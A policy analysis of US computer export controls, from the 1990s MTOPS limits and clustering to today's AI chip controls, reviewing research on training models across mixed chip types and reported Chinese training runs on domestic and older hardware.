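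GAO pictured two clusters, one at Clemson University in South Carolina and one at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a tier 3 country. A second Indian facility, which the Commerce Department had listed as a risk for weapons proliferation, advertised that it had joined workstations with commercial network equipment. GAO gave no speeds for the Indian systems, so they are evidence that the technique had spread but not that India had reached 70,000 MTOPS. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox found in 1999 that Chinese users were clustering low-end machines.

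Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, but that operating a cluster was harder than building one. A working installation has to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between processors, disks and archives. Supercomputer makers sold software that automated these tasks, while owners of home-made clusters had to do them by hand. Livermore thought the manual work would be much less of an obstacle in countries where skilled labour was plentiful and cheap.

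The law required the president to tell Congress what military work a higher limit would allow. The 1998 Stanford study listed 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the president's August 2000 report covered 22 of them. The White House also told Congress that foreign buyers could build clusters cheaply, but it left clusters out when it calculated the limit and did not mention the 70,000 figure. GAO wrote that if the White House had included this information, it would have been plain that the control was ineffective.

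The Commerce and Defense departments generally agreed with GAO about clustering and the weakness of MTOPS. They rejected its main recommendation, a panel of experts to look for a better system, saying they were already studying the question. GAO asked both departments for documents describing this work and received none. GAO also wanted the Defense Department to work out how to respond to the military gains other countries might make. Commerce answered that the best countermeasure was to keep American forces supplied with better computers.

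### The search for a better measure

MTOPS was unreliable even for a single machine. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock rate, the number of cycles it completes per second. It did not account for how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory, how much data the machine's internal channels carried or how its processors were connected. Specialists who met in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, and they expected the error to grow.

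The advisory committee examined three replacements, which GAO describes in its report:

- **Counting processors.** A computer with, say, eight or more would need a licence. This would have been simple and would not have needed revision with every new chip. But specialists did not agree on what counted as one processor, and some processors were far more capable than others.
- **Measuring electrical power.** Japan used a ratio of watts to MTOPS, adjusted for the size of the box, for environmental purposes. The committee rejected it because two equally fast computers could get different scores if their boxes or disk drives differed.
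- **Running a standard test.** The committee considered Linpack, a widely used benchmark. The score changed with the operating system, which the exporter might not know, and industry representatives expected designers to find ways around any test that the government chose.

Each would have rated one machine more or less accurately, but a buyer could still have ordered a hundred machines under the limit and connected them after delivery.

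GAO collected nine more ideas. One was to control the switches and interface cards that link computers, but officials and companies told GAO that factories worldwide made this equipment and sold it cheaply. Another was to raise the performance limit to whatever a cluster could reach. None of the twelve ideas was to limit a buyer's total computing power, and the government would have struggled to enforce such a limit. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that about 700 checks on computers already sent to China were still outstanding.

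### The dispute of 2002

In January 2002 President Bush raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The administration argued that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, and that these servers would rate about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO auditors contacted the ten companies and found that only Unisys was making such a server by May (*Export Controls*, 2002).

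The Commerce Department defended the increase by quoting GAO's 2000 conclusion that clustering had made the controls ineffective. GAO answered that clusters were still slower than single machines and hard to operate, and that a higher limit would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build. Both of GAO's positions can be right. The control had failed to cap countries' computing power, but it still made that power harder to obtain, and each increase in the limit reduced the difficulty.

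Government agencies disagreed about how much of a handicap clustering was. A Defense Department study of October 2001 found that clusters did not match the overall performance of American vendors' stand-alone machines, and concluded that foreign clusters did not justify decontrolling every class of fast computer. Two senior Defense offices thought that clusters could already exceed 190,000 MTOPS, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and another Defense agency believed that countries of concern still faced serious obstacles. The State Department agreed with the two offices, writing that clusters could do the same job in the "vast majority" of applications, if sometimes a little more slowly, and that Los Alamos and Livermore were moving from central mainframes to distributed systems.

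McLoughlin and Fergusson recount that a Russian nuclear laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, and that a Chinese military institute in Changsha bought a Sun computer without a licence in 1997. These buyers evidently did not regard a home-made cluster as an equal substitute for a complete machine. But the Chinese purchase, at least, came two years before the report of 70,000 MTOPS, and clusters improved quickly in those two years.

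By then MTOPS had few defenders. GAO, the Defense Science Board and CSIS had all recommended dropping it, and CSIS wanted to end the hardware controls entirely. President Clinton had said in January 2001 that he also supported ending the controls. But Congress had written MTOPS into a 1998 law, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing its MTOPS provisions.

### Adjusted peak performance

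In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with **adjusted peak performance**, using a formula that a panel of government and industry representatives had agreed on in 2004. The new measure counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, the kind that scientific simulation needs. The formula multiplies each processor's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 for a vector processor (one designed to apply a single instruction to a long row of numbers) and by 0.3 for any other, then adds the results. The total is in weighted teraflops, and the limit for tier 3 countries was 0.75.

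The formula adds up the processors in one computer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that a cluster connected by a standard network, such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, has the rating of its fastest single server, however many servers it contains. The Bureau says this continued its practice under MTOPS. The exporter must add up the processors in all the servers only if a manufacturer designed the network specially for its own machines, as in a Cray supercomputer.

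The Bureau's worked example is a server with four processors, each capable of 0.0052 trillion operations per second. Its rating is 4 × 0.0052 × 0.3 = 0.00624. A cluster of 1,024 such servers on Ethernet contains 4,096 processors but has the same rating as one server, less than a hundredth of the limit. The guide rates a Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors of the same speed at 6.39, more than eight times the limit. The two systems have the same peak speed, but only the Cray needed a licence for China.

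The Bureau of Industry and Security treated specialised machines differently from clusters of ordinary computers because some military problems ran much better on specialised machines, and few enough companies made them for controls to be workable. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) also explained that the limit of 0.75 reflected what Chinese clusters of ordinary computers had already achieved on the list of the world's 500 fastest. In effect, the government gave up controlling such clusters and concentrated on the specialised machines. GAO nevertheless recorded its recommendation for an expert panel as implemented. The Bureau raised the limit again in 2016, according to its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*.

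Adjusted peak performance would be useless for controlling AI chips. AI developers train mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and a chip that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic rates zero however fast it is. TPP counts operations on short numbers by design, although critics of MTOPS had complained that counting them inflated the ratings of ordinary computers.

### How well the comparison fits AI chips

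James Lewis, a critic of the present controls, regards the MTOPS episode as a direct precedent. In *H200*, he argues that buyers got around the old limits by combining weaker chips, that constant improvement made the limits obsolete, and that the restrictions encouraged China to build its own chip industry. The record supports the first two points well. The third is harder to establish, since China had other reasons to want one.

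The clearest difference from the 1990s is the supply of chips. A cluster builder in 2000 used the same processors as home and office computers, which companies in many countries assembled and sold by the tens of thousands a month. No government could have kept those processors from a determined customer. Data-centre AI chips come from a few designers and even fewer factories, and they need high-bandwidth memory, which only a handful of companies make. Gaming cards are the closest modern equivalent of the mass-market processor, and the Bureau exempted most of them from its 2023 limits.

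AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* estimates that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much AI computing power as China. By the same article's figures, the H200 has only about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C, so much of the gap must come from America having more chips and newer ones. A country that could freely buy any quantity of slightly weaker chips would not be so far behind unless it chose to spend much less. The ratio doesn't separate the effect of export controls from that of American companies' larger budgets.

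Training a large model also demands more of the network than many of the jobs that ran on early clusters, especially when a single layer is split across several chips. In 2000 a buyer could get suitable links from almost any supplier, but the fastest links between AI chips are usually designed by the chipmaker.

In other ways, today's controls are in a weaker position than those of the 1990s. Some problems then could not be divided among many processors, and officials could at least try to restrict the specialised machines needed to solve them. Industry experts estimated the market for such machines at around 300 a year. Officials have no equivalent machine to restrict for AI training, because the leading American companies also train on clusters.

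The two periods also differ in how much a delay matters. A weapons designer needs to solve a particular problem, and a slower computer may be good enough. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, about a quarter of the speed of a mass-produced processor some years later. AI developers compete with one another, and a model that takes three times as long to train may be out of date by the time it is finished. A control that only raises costs could therefore matter more now than it did in 2000.

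The Los Alamos officials' distinction between building and operating a cluster applies to both periods. An AI developer can connect several thousand chips fairly quickly, but keeping them synchronised and busy for weeks takes experienced engineers and good software. An export threshold on chips can make that work harder, but it cannot stop people from getting better at it. In 2002 some American intelligence analysts still believed clustering was a serious obstacle for countries of concern, but within four years the Bureau was citing Chinese clusters as a reason for its new limit. Those clusters were ranked by their results on a benchmark, which is easier to run than a full programme of daily work, but they still showed real progress.

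### What one case can prove

The MTOPS episode shows that limiting the power of each machine does not by itself limit a buyer's total computing power, and that a government can keep such a limit for years after its own specialists have explained the problem. It doesn't show how much clustering would help a buyer when chips are scarce, because chips were not scarce in the 1990s.

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* judges that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", even though people at the time constantly complained that it did not. By that standard, GAO's criticisms alone would not show that the computer controls achieved nothing. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues instead that the Soviet Union did obtain key technologies but failed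 because its economy could not absorb them or spread their use. Chinese companies are much better at this, so a control that seemed to work against the Soviet Union may do less against China.

Judging how much the computer controls achieved requires knowing what China's weapons programmes would have done with unrestricted machines, and how long they took without them. In 1998, GAO recommended that the Defense Department find out how countries of concern used fast computers for military work, and at what speeds. The department still had not done so four years later, after the limit had been raised several times.

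## Engineering experiments that train one model on different kinds of chip

A Chinese developer today might own A800s from 2023, H20s from 2024 and some of Huawei's Ascend chips, with too few of any one kind for a large training run. If engineers can train one model on all of them, the size of the collection matters more than the quality of its best chips, and limits on individual chips become less effective. If they can't, the developer has separate clusters that are each too small for a large run.

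Researchers were working on training one model across different kinds of chip before the 2022 controls. *HetPipe* (2020) presents a system for training on groups of mixed and "possibly whimpy" graphics processors. Later experiments have used more than a thousand chips. Some of the results look almost too good, with mixed clusters reaching 98 percent of the speed of an all-Nvidia one or exceeding the combined speed of their parts. How much these figures mean depends heavily on what the researchers compared.

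### Why mixing chips is hard

One slow chip delays every step of a training run, and in a pipeline it delays every portion of data. If a fast chip needs 10 milliseconds for its layers and a slow one needs 20, the pipeline finishes a portion every 20 milliseconds, and the fast chip is idle half the time.

Giving a faster chip more layers works only if it has enough memory for them. For each layer, the chip has to store the parameters, their gradients, the records that the software keeps for adjusting each parameter, and the intermediate results that the backward pass will need. Faster chips don't always have more memory. In *Zorse*, Guo, Daudjee and colleagues (2025) trained models on Nvidia's V100 and T4, which both had 16 gigabytes although the V100 has about twice the peak speed.

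The loss of efficiency can be large even when the chips are nearly alike. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ETH*, combined two grades of Huawei's Ascend 910B with the same amount of memory and peak speeds about 20 percent apart. They used two existing programs, Metis and HexiScale, to divide the model's layers among the chips. With a model of 350 million parameters, the slowest chip took about 1.3 times as long as the fastest. With 175 billion parameters it took about 1.9 times as long, because memory limits kept the programs from dividing the layers by speed. Without those limits the ratio would have stayed below 1.15.

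Chips of different makes also can't exchange data directly. Each maker writes its own communication library (Nvidia's is NCCL, AMD's is RCCL), and much of the code runs on the chip and relies on that maker's programming tools. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *HetCCL*, explain that developers can fall back on general-purpose libraries such as Gloo, which work with any make but transfer data indirectly. Gloo copies the data from the chip to the server's main memory, sends it across the network, and copies it again onto the receiving chip. In their measurements, the two copies between chip and main memory took 3.8 times as long as the copies within chip memory that a direct transfer needs.

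This problem arises only between servers, because makers sell AI chips in complete servers that each contain one kind of chip. Data passing between chips of different makes therefore never uses the fast links inside a server, so the slower NVLink that made the A800 legal to export in 2022 does not slow it.

The last obstacle is that different makes of chip give slightly different answers to the same calculation. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the result, and different makes add in different orders. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the computer adds the 4s one at a time, because each is lost in rounding, but to 1,010 if it adds the 4s together first. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of four kinds of chip and compared its error at each step with that of the same model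 on Nvidia A100s. The average difference ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 percent, within the 1.5 percent they had set as acceptable. This is a reasonable check for faulty code, but 300 steps are too few to show whether small differences build up over a run of many weeks.

### A split that fits but wastes the faster chip

In *MemX*, Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026) give an example in which the best division of the work doesn't fit in memory. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers on a pipeline of two makes of chip. Chip X has a peak speed of about 300 trillion operations per second and 32 gigabytes of memory, while chip Y has a peak of about 256 trillion and 64 gigabytes. X's peak speed is only 17 percent higher, but Meng and colleagues put its real training speed at about 1.9 times Y's, because the two makers' software differs in quality.

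Suppose X needs one unit of time per layer and Y needs 1.9. The slower of the two stages then determines how often a portion of data leaves the pipeline:

| Layers on X and Y | Time on X | Time on Y | Time between finished portions | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 and 11 | 21 | 20.9 | 21 | 100% |
| 8 and 24 | 8 | 45.6 | 45.6 | 46% |

Giving X 21 layers and Y 11 would balance the work, but it requires more than X's 32 gigabytes of memory, so the run crashes. Giving X 8 layers and Y 24 fits, but it runs at only 46 percent of the balanced speed and leaves X idle 82 percent of the time. If Y had room for all 32 layers, it would take 60.8 units of time alone, so adding X, which is almost twice as fast, raises the speed by only a third.

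The speeds Meng and colleagues measured complicate this. The 8:24 split ran at 55 trillion operations per second, compared with 70 for X running its 8 layers alone and 86 for Y running its 24. Those figures make X the slower chip, which doesn't fit the factor of 1.9. The researchers add 70 and 86 and conclude that the pair achieved 35 percent of the combined 156. That is right only if 55 is the total for both chips, but it is more likely an average per chip, a unit they use elsewhere. If Y runs at 86 and does three quarters of the work, the pair should reach about 115 in total, or 57 per chip, which is close to the measured 55. On that reading, the pair achieved about 70 percent of its combined speed. The loss could therefore be anywhere from 30 to 65 percent, so the example is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is.

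### How engineers reduce the loss

**Unequal stages** are the oldest remedy. Each pipeline stage uses one kind of chip, and the software assigns each kind as many layers as its speed and memory allow. Chips of different makes then exchange only the light traffic between stages, while the maker's own library handles the heavy traffic within each stage. Tang and colleagues also put the chips with the most memory first, because early stages keep intermediate results for more portions of data at once. On a cluster of 1,408 chips of two kinds, going back to a uniform division made each training step 26 percent longer, while going back to slower communication through main memory added only 10 percent.

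Engineers can also reduce how much of a chip's memory the layers use. In *recomputation*, the chip discards intermediate results after the forward pass and calculates them again when it needs them. Meng and colleagues choose a setting for each stage separately, so that only the chips short of memory do the extra work. On six older Nvidia chips, one form of recomputation saved only 7.6 percent of peak memory and took 8.5 percent more time, while a stronger form saved 13.9 percent and took 19.2 percent more time. Guo and colleagues instead move layers not in use to the server's main memory and fetch each group back shortly before the chip needs it.

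**Unequal batches** can divide the work more finely than unequal layers can. A model with 40 layers in eight stages has five layers per stage, so moving one layer changes a stage's work by 20 percent. A batch has far more examples than a model has layers (at least 251 times as many for DeepSeek's V3). Yu and colleagues therefore build several pipelines, each with a complete copy of the model, and give the faster pipelines more examples. The extra examples need almost no extra memory, because they pass through the chips one portion at a time. When the researchers gradually reduced the memory of the faster chips in a test with 13 billion parameters, the ratio between the slowest and fastest chip rose from 1.11 to 1.87 with unequal layers but never exceeded 1.17 with unequal batches.

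The drawback is that different kinds of chip now have to average their gradients with one another, and they may hold different-sized slices of the model. Yu and colleagues repackage the gradients into matching blocks before sending them. Their system still spends slightly more time on communication than its rivals, but makes up for it by spending less time on computation.

**A common communication layer** lets chips of different makes exchange data without going through main memory. In the version by Wang and colleagues, the server's ordinary processor sets up each transfer, but the data go straight from one chip's memory to the network card and on to the other chip's memory. Averaging gradients also requires addition, and writing code for that on every make of chip would take a lot of work. Wang and colleagues instead send the incoming numbers to a neighbouring chip of the same make as the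 destination, then use that maker's own library to add the two sets together.

Their library moved data 17 to 19 times as fast as Gloo. Combining data across different makers' chips still ran at no more than 71 percent of the speed that the slower maker's library reached on its own chips. Hu, Jia and colleagues built a similar bridge, and their paper *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports that training often froze during development. The two makers' libraries look almost the same to a programmer, but making them work together took long debugging.

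**Automatic search** programs choose among these options. For a 32-layer model on 16 chips, Meng and colleagues count about 100 million configurations, which would take decades to try. They time a few hundred and train a small statistical model to predict the times for the rest. They can then compare 31,240 configurations in under half a minute, with an average error of 12 percent in the predicted time. The search by Tang and colleagues took 12 seconds for 1,408 chips. These programs automate one hard part of running a mixed cluster, but engineers still have to get the communication working and keep it working.

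### What the experiments compared

An early large test came in May 2024, when Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HETHUB*, trained a model of 140 billion parameters on 128 AMD chips and 640 of an unnamed make. It and the later experiments use very different baselines:

| Experiment | Chips on one run | Largest model, parameters | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 768 of two makes | 140 billion | a theoretical upper limit | up to 97.5% |
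| Tang and colleagues | 1,024 of four kinds | 100 billion | the summed speed of four separate runs | 104% with a larger batch, 77% with the same batch |
| Yu and colleagues | 1,024 of two Ascend grades | 175 billion | two other mixed-chip programs | 1.2 to 2 times as fast |
| Guo and colleagues | 20 to 128 of several Nvidia generations | 65 billion | three other programs | 15 to 63% of peak speed |
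| Wang and colleagues | four servers, half Nvidia A800 | 8 billion | two A800 servers | 56% more throughput |
| Hu and colleagues | 8 Nvidia H200 and 8 AMD MI325X | 8 billion | 8 H200 | 98% and 94% |

The result of Xu and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, and it depends on the assumptions behind a ceiling they calculated themselves. Their argument for mixing chips is still a good summary of the hope behind this work. They suppose that a training run needs 900 H100s and that the developer has 500, along with 400 Huawei chips and 700 from AMD. At the peak speeds they give, the combined speed of these chips is 99.6 percent of that of 900 H100s. The later experiments help to show how much of that combined peak speed a real training run can use.

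Tang and colleagues trained the model on 256 chips of each kind separately, then divided the speed of the mixed cluster by the sum of those separate speeds. The ratio was 109 percent for 768 chips of three kinds and 104 percent for 1,024 chips of four kinds. They call this speedup "superlinear", but it does not mean that mixing chips created computing power. The highest ratio across all their configurations, the largest of which had 2,432 chips, was 116 percent.

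The speedup is real, but it is partly due to the separate runs using some chips inefficiently. Chip D has more than 1.5 times the peak speed of an A100 but only 32 gigabytes of memory. Run separately, it processed 99.5 tokens per second, or about 60 trillion operations per second by the six-operations rule, which is at most 13 percent of its peak. In a mixed cluster, a chip like this can take a stage that needs less memory, so it no longer needs workarounds that slow it down.

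The ratios also depend on batch size. In the runs that beat the sum, the mixed cluster processed a batch as large as all the separate batches put together. When Tang and colleagues kept the batch at 2 million tokens, the ratios fell to 90 percent for three kinds of chip and 77 percent for four. Their figures imply that adding the 256 chips of kind D to the other 768 at that batch size raised the speed by about 9,600 tokens per second, less than two fifths of what the same chips managed alone. Neither pair of ratios isolates the effect of mixing, because a cluster of 1,024 identical chips would also fall short of four clusters of 256 if its batch were no larger than each of theirs, and a larger batch makes each token somewhat less useful for training. A cluster of the same size with the same batch but only one kind of chip would have been a better baseline.

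The 1,024 chips processed at most about 114,000 tokens per second, roughly the work of 170 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take such a cluster more than four and a half years. The chips lost little speed when combined, but each one was slow. Matching 10,000 H100s at the same efficiency would take about 60,000 of these chips.

Hu and colleagues trained two models on a mix of Nvidia and AMD chips, reaching 98.2 percent of Nvidia-only speed for one and 94.4 percent for the other. The comparison must be per chip, since the mixed system had 16 chips and the baseline 8. The AMD server alone was within 3 percent of the Nvidia server on the first model and within 8 percent on the second. Compared with the average of the two servers, the mixed system was about half a percent slower on the first model and 2 percent slower on the second. This is a good result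 for the communication software, but it is weak evidence about combining strong chips with weak ones, because Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are both fast, and each is powerful enough to need a licence for export to China. The test was also small, running on two servers for 500 steps.

Wang and colleagues report that their library shortened each training step by up to 16.9 percent, but that is compared with the slow route through main memory. Their comparison with two A800 servers is more useful here. With one A800 server and one from another make, each step took 7.6 percent longer than with two A800 servers. Four mixed servers delivered 56 percent more throughput than the two A800 servers. Perfect scaling would have given about 95 percent more, so the mixed cluster reached roughly 80 percent of the throughput expected from perfect scaling. With eight servers, that figure falls to about 60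 percent at best. Some of this loss probably comes from spreading a small model over many servers, and would occur with identical chips too.

Yu and colleagues compare their system only with other programs for mixed clusters, so a doubling of speed shows that the older programs were poor, but not how close the new one comes to the speed of a cluster of identical chips. They also had an easier task than the others, since all grades of the Ascend 910B run the same software. In one of their smaller tests, which may matter more for export controls, they combined A100s with Nvidia's RTX 3090, a gaming card of the kind that BIS mostly exempted in 2023. Their system trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on these chips 1.4 to 1.95 times as fast as the older programs did.

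### Old chips with the same total speed

Guo and colleagues' experiments come closest to the situation of a buyer who has only older chips. They rented three clusters of Nvidia chips with fairly similar total peak speeds but very different mixes of chips. The first had 4 H100s and 16 A100s. The second had 64 chips of four kinds. The third had 128 chips, 96 of them T4s and the rest V100s and A10Gs, in two data-centre regions. Most of the third cluster could be exported to China without a 3A090 licence, because the V100 is within the 2023 limits and the T4, with a TPP of 1,040, is below the floor of 1,600.

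| Cluster | Total peak, trillion operations per second | Share of peak, 7 billion parameters | Share of peak, 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 newer chips | about 8,300 | 52% | 63% |
| 64 mixed chips | about 7,800 | 43% | 34% |
| 128 older chips | about 10,000 | 39% | 15% |

On the small model, the 128 older chips did 90 percent as much arithmetic per second as the 20 newer ones. On the larger model they did 29 percent as much, even though their combined peak speed was higher. At that rate, the whole cluster did the work of about four H100s.

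The comparison is imperfect because the older cluster had slow links between its two regions, which a developer with its own data centre could avoid, and its training run used shorter passages of text. The measure of utilisation also includes arithmetic that the chips repeat to save memory, so the useful share is lower in every case. But the older cluster's lower utilisation is consistent with how training works. With 16 gigabytes per chip, a larger model has to be spread over more chips, which then spend more of their time moving data. Frontier models have far more than 33 billion parameters, so the older cluster would probably do even worse at training one. Adding up the peak speeds of chips like these greatly overstates the computing power a buyer can use.

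The same experiments show how much speed better software can recover. On the 20 newer chips, a general-purpose program training the 33-billion-parameter model reached 11 percent of peak speed. Two programs designed for mixed clusters reached 23 and 37 percent, and the researchers' own program reached 63 percent. Switching from the first program to the last would give a developer more than five times the work from the same chips.

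### How far the results carry

All of these experiments are much smaller than a frontier training run. The largest used 2,432 chips and most used far fewer, while Xu and colleagues say GPT-4, a 2023 model, was trained on about 25,000 A100s. The mixed clusters also ran only briefly. Yu and colleagues checked the learning curve of a 70-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps and found differences of about 0.1 percent between their system and others. That is somewhat reassuring, but a run on 17 trillion tokens, in batches of 8 million, takes about two million steps. During a run that long, chips fail and engineers have to restart the work, and a cluster with several makes of chip can fail in more ways.

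The models are also simpler than many that developers now train, because they are dense, meaning that every token uses all the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek's V3, each token goes to a few of many sub-networks, which usually sit on different chips, so traffic across the cluster is heavy and irregular. Yu and colleagues and Meng and colleagues both leave this kind of model for later work. Since mixed clusters are weakest in communication, success with dense models may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models.

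The people who built each system also ran the tests and chose the baseline. Later studies provide a partial check because they used earlier systems as baselines. HexiScale was a baseline in three of these studies and did badly in all of them, running out of memory in some tests and training much more slowly in others. It may have been a worse system, or researchers may spend less time tuning a competitor's program than their own. Either explanation is a reason to discount headline speedups somewhat.

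Several of the Chinese teams also don't name their chips, and Wang and colleagues cite confidentiality. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the TPP of these clusters or repeat the tests on the same hardware.

Still, the finding that mixed chips can train one model is solid. Independent teams have done it with different makes of chip, and the methods follow from well-understood properties of training. On clusters of up to about a thousand chips, a reasonable guess is that a good team gets between three quarters and all of what the separate groups of chips would deliver. The range for ten or fifty thousand chips is much harder to guess because none of these studies tested clusters that large.

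### Who does this work

Most of the recent work comes from Chinese universities and state-backed laboratories. Tang and colleagues are at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Wang and colleagues are mainly from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Meng and colleagues are mostly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Xu and colleagues come from the start-up Infinigence-AI, China Mobile's research institute and several universities, including Tsinghua. Yu and colleagues are mostly at the University of Macau. Public funds paid for at least some of this work. For example, Meng and colleagues had a grant from China's science ministry.

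Export controls are probably one motive for these experiments. Meng and colleagues cite "geopolitical tensions and supply chain shortages" as a reason large clusters of one make of chip have become harder to build. The teams' other reasons are unrelated to the controls. Companies buy chips in batches, so a data centre accumulates several generations. Companies also want to avoid depending on one supplier, and customers who rent from a cloud company take whatever chips are available.

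Organisations outside China have the same problems. Guo et al., at the University of Waterloo in Canada and at Microsoft, point out that most organisations can't afford a new cluster every year, and that cloud customers often struggle to reserve more than 32 chips of one kind. Software for mixed clusters would therefore have improved without export controls, although the controls give Chinese developers a stronger reason to use it. Much of this software is free to download, including the code from Yu et al. and Meng et al., so a Chinese company with a mixed stock of chips can start from programs that already work.

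## Reported Chinese training runs on older, reduced, domestic and mixed hardware

Chinese companies have reported training runs much larger than any of the experiments on mixed clusters, including one on about 50,000 chips. These runs are good evidence that a developer can replace Nvidia's best chips with a larger number of other chips. But nearly all of them used a single kind of chip, so they provide very little evidence that a developer can pool several kinds.

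Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens of text, usually takes most of the computing power. In post-training, developers refine the model on instructions and practice tasks. A headline saying that a company "trained" a model on Chinese chips may refer to either stage.

| Model | Date | Chips | Number | Stage | Who reported it |
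|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark V3.5 | 2024 | Huawei Ascend | a cluster of about 10,000 | not specified | Chinese trade press |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | Nvidia H800 | 2,048 | both | DeepSeek |
| Ling-Plus | March 2025 | five unnamed types | not given | pretraining | Ant Group |
| RoboBrain 2.5 | January 2026 | Moore Threads MTT S5000 | about 1,000 | both | Chinese trade press |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | Ascend 910C | at least 1,000 | post-training only | Shenzhen government |
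| JuZhou 1.0 (images) | June 2026 | Hygon K100 AI | 224 | both | its developers |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | Chinese, reportedly Ascend | about 50,000 | both | Meituan; the press for the make |
| ERNIE 5.1 | by July 2026 | Baidu Kunlun | not given | not specified | Chinese trade press |
| Xing4.1-Preview | November 2026 | Ascend 910C | 8,192 | pretraining | China Telecom |
| Seed-OSS | by December 2026 | Chinese, unnamed | not given | pretraining | ByteDance |

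Of these ten runs, seven used one make of Chinese chip and one used a single model of Nvidia chip. ByteDance has not named its chips. Only the Ling-Plus run used several kinds of chip, and it seems to have used them one kind at a time.

### DeepSeek's A100s and H800s

DeepSeek started with about 10,000 A100s that its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought before the October 2022 rule.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. According to the company's technical report of December 2024, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,048 chips just under two months, or 2.66 million chip-hours. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the six-operations rule, and each chip did about 340 trillion useful operations per second. That is 35 percent of the H800's peak at 16 bits, though DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where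 the peak is twice as high.

To compensate for the slower links, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every H800 to manage communication, and wrote a schedule that overlaps most of the traffic with arithmetic. V3 is strong evidence that a limit on link speed doesn't prevent large training runs. It is much weaker evidence about whether the present limits prevent them, because the H800 far exceeds those limits.

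### Ling-Plus and its five kinds of chip

Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, has published the most detailed account of pretraining a large model on several kinds of chip. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Every FLOP Counts*, describe how they pretrained Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion parameters, on 9 trillion tokens. They list five devices, from the easiest to obtain (A) to the hardest (E), with what they consider a fair hourly price. The last column divides that price by the chip's peak speed:

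| Device | Peak, trillion operations per second | Memory, GB | Yuan per hour | Yuan per hour for each 100 trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | 7 | 1.89 |
| B | 120 | 96 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| C | 312 | 80 | 10 | 3.21 |
| D | 989 | 80 | 27.5 | 2.78 |
| E | 147 | 96 | 5.64 | 3.84 |

Ant doesn't name the devices, but the figures for C match the A100 and A800, those for D match the H100 and H800, and those for E match the H20. A and B match no Nvidia data-centre chip and are probably Chinese. Only B and E have a TPP below 4,800.

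Zeng and colleagues estimate that training on a trillion tokens costs 6.35 million yuan on device D and 5.08 million yuan on a "lower-specification" system, a saving of 20 percent. Over all 9 trillion tokens, the saving would be about 11 million yuan.

The saving depends heavily on which weaker chip a developer can get. Per unit of peak speed, only A is cheaper than D, while B, C and E cost 15 to 38 percent more. The cheaper system therefore probably used A, which Ant also compares with D in its benchmark results. If so, the prices imply about 726,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens on A and 231,000 on D, so roughly three A chips replaced one D. Utilisation would then have been about 18 percent on A, slightly below the 21 percent on D.

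Both percentages are low. DeepSeek reported 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens for V3, which uses 28 percent more parameters per token than Ling-Plus. At Ant's price for device D, those hours would cost 4.95 million yuan, slightly less than Ant's estimate for its cheaper system. A better-engineered run on premium chips could therefore have eliminated the whole saving. Export controls probably also raise the price of D in China. If so, part of the 20 percent saving reflects scarcity rather than the merits of the weaker chips.

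It isn't clear that the five devices ever worked together. Zeng and colleagues write about "switching" between kinds of chip and "migrating" training from one platform to another. They don't describe two makes of chip sharing a training step, as in a strictly heterogeneous cluster. They did adopt a training method that would suit such a cluster. Each group of chips trains separately for a while before the groups combine their parameters, and a faster group can take more steps before each exchange. Ant calculates that this could raise speed by up to 66 percent when some machines lag behind, but that figure is for slow machines in general, not for Ling-Plus on mixed makes of chip.

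Using clusters in turn is easier than using them together, because chips in different clusters never have to keep pace with one another. The developer saves the state of the model at one site, copies it to another and continues there. The developer can use whichever cluster is free, but the run is only as fast as the cluster it is on, so four clusters of 2,000 chips don't provide the speed of 8,000.

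Moving the run between platforms also caused problems. Ant's engineers first checked that the basic operations gave consistent answers on each platform, but after the move the model's error still fell along a different path. They had to compare the calculations module by module, first forwards through the model and then backwards. They found faults in how the software split layers between chips, in some communication operations and in the component that chooses which expert sub-networks handle each token. Each fault looked negligible in a short test, but its effects accumulated over many steps. The 300-step comparisons by Tang and colleagues could easily have missed such faults.

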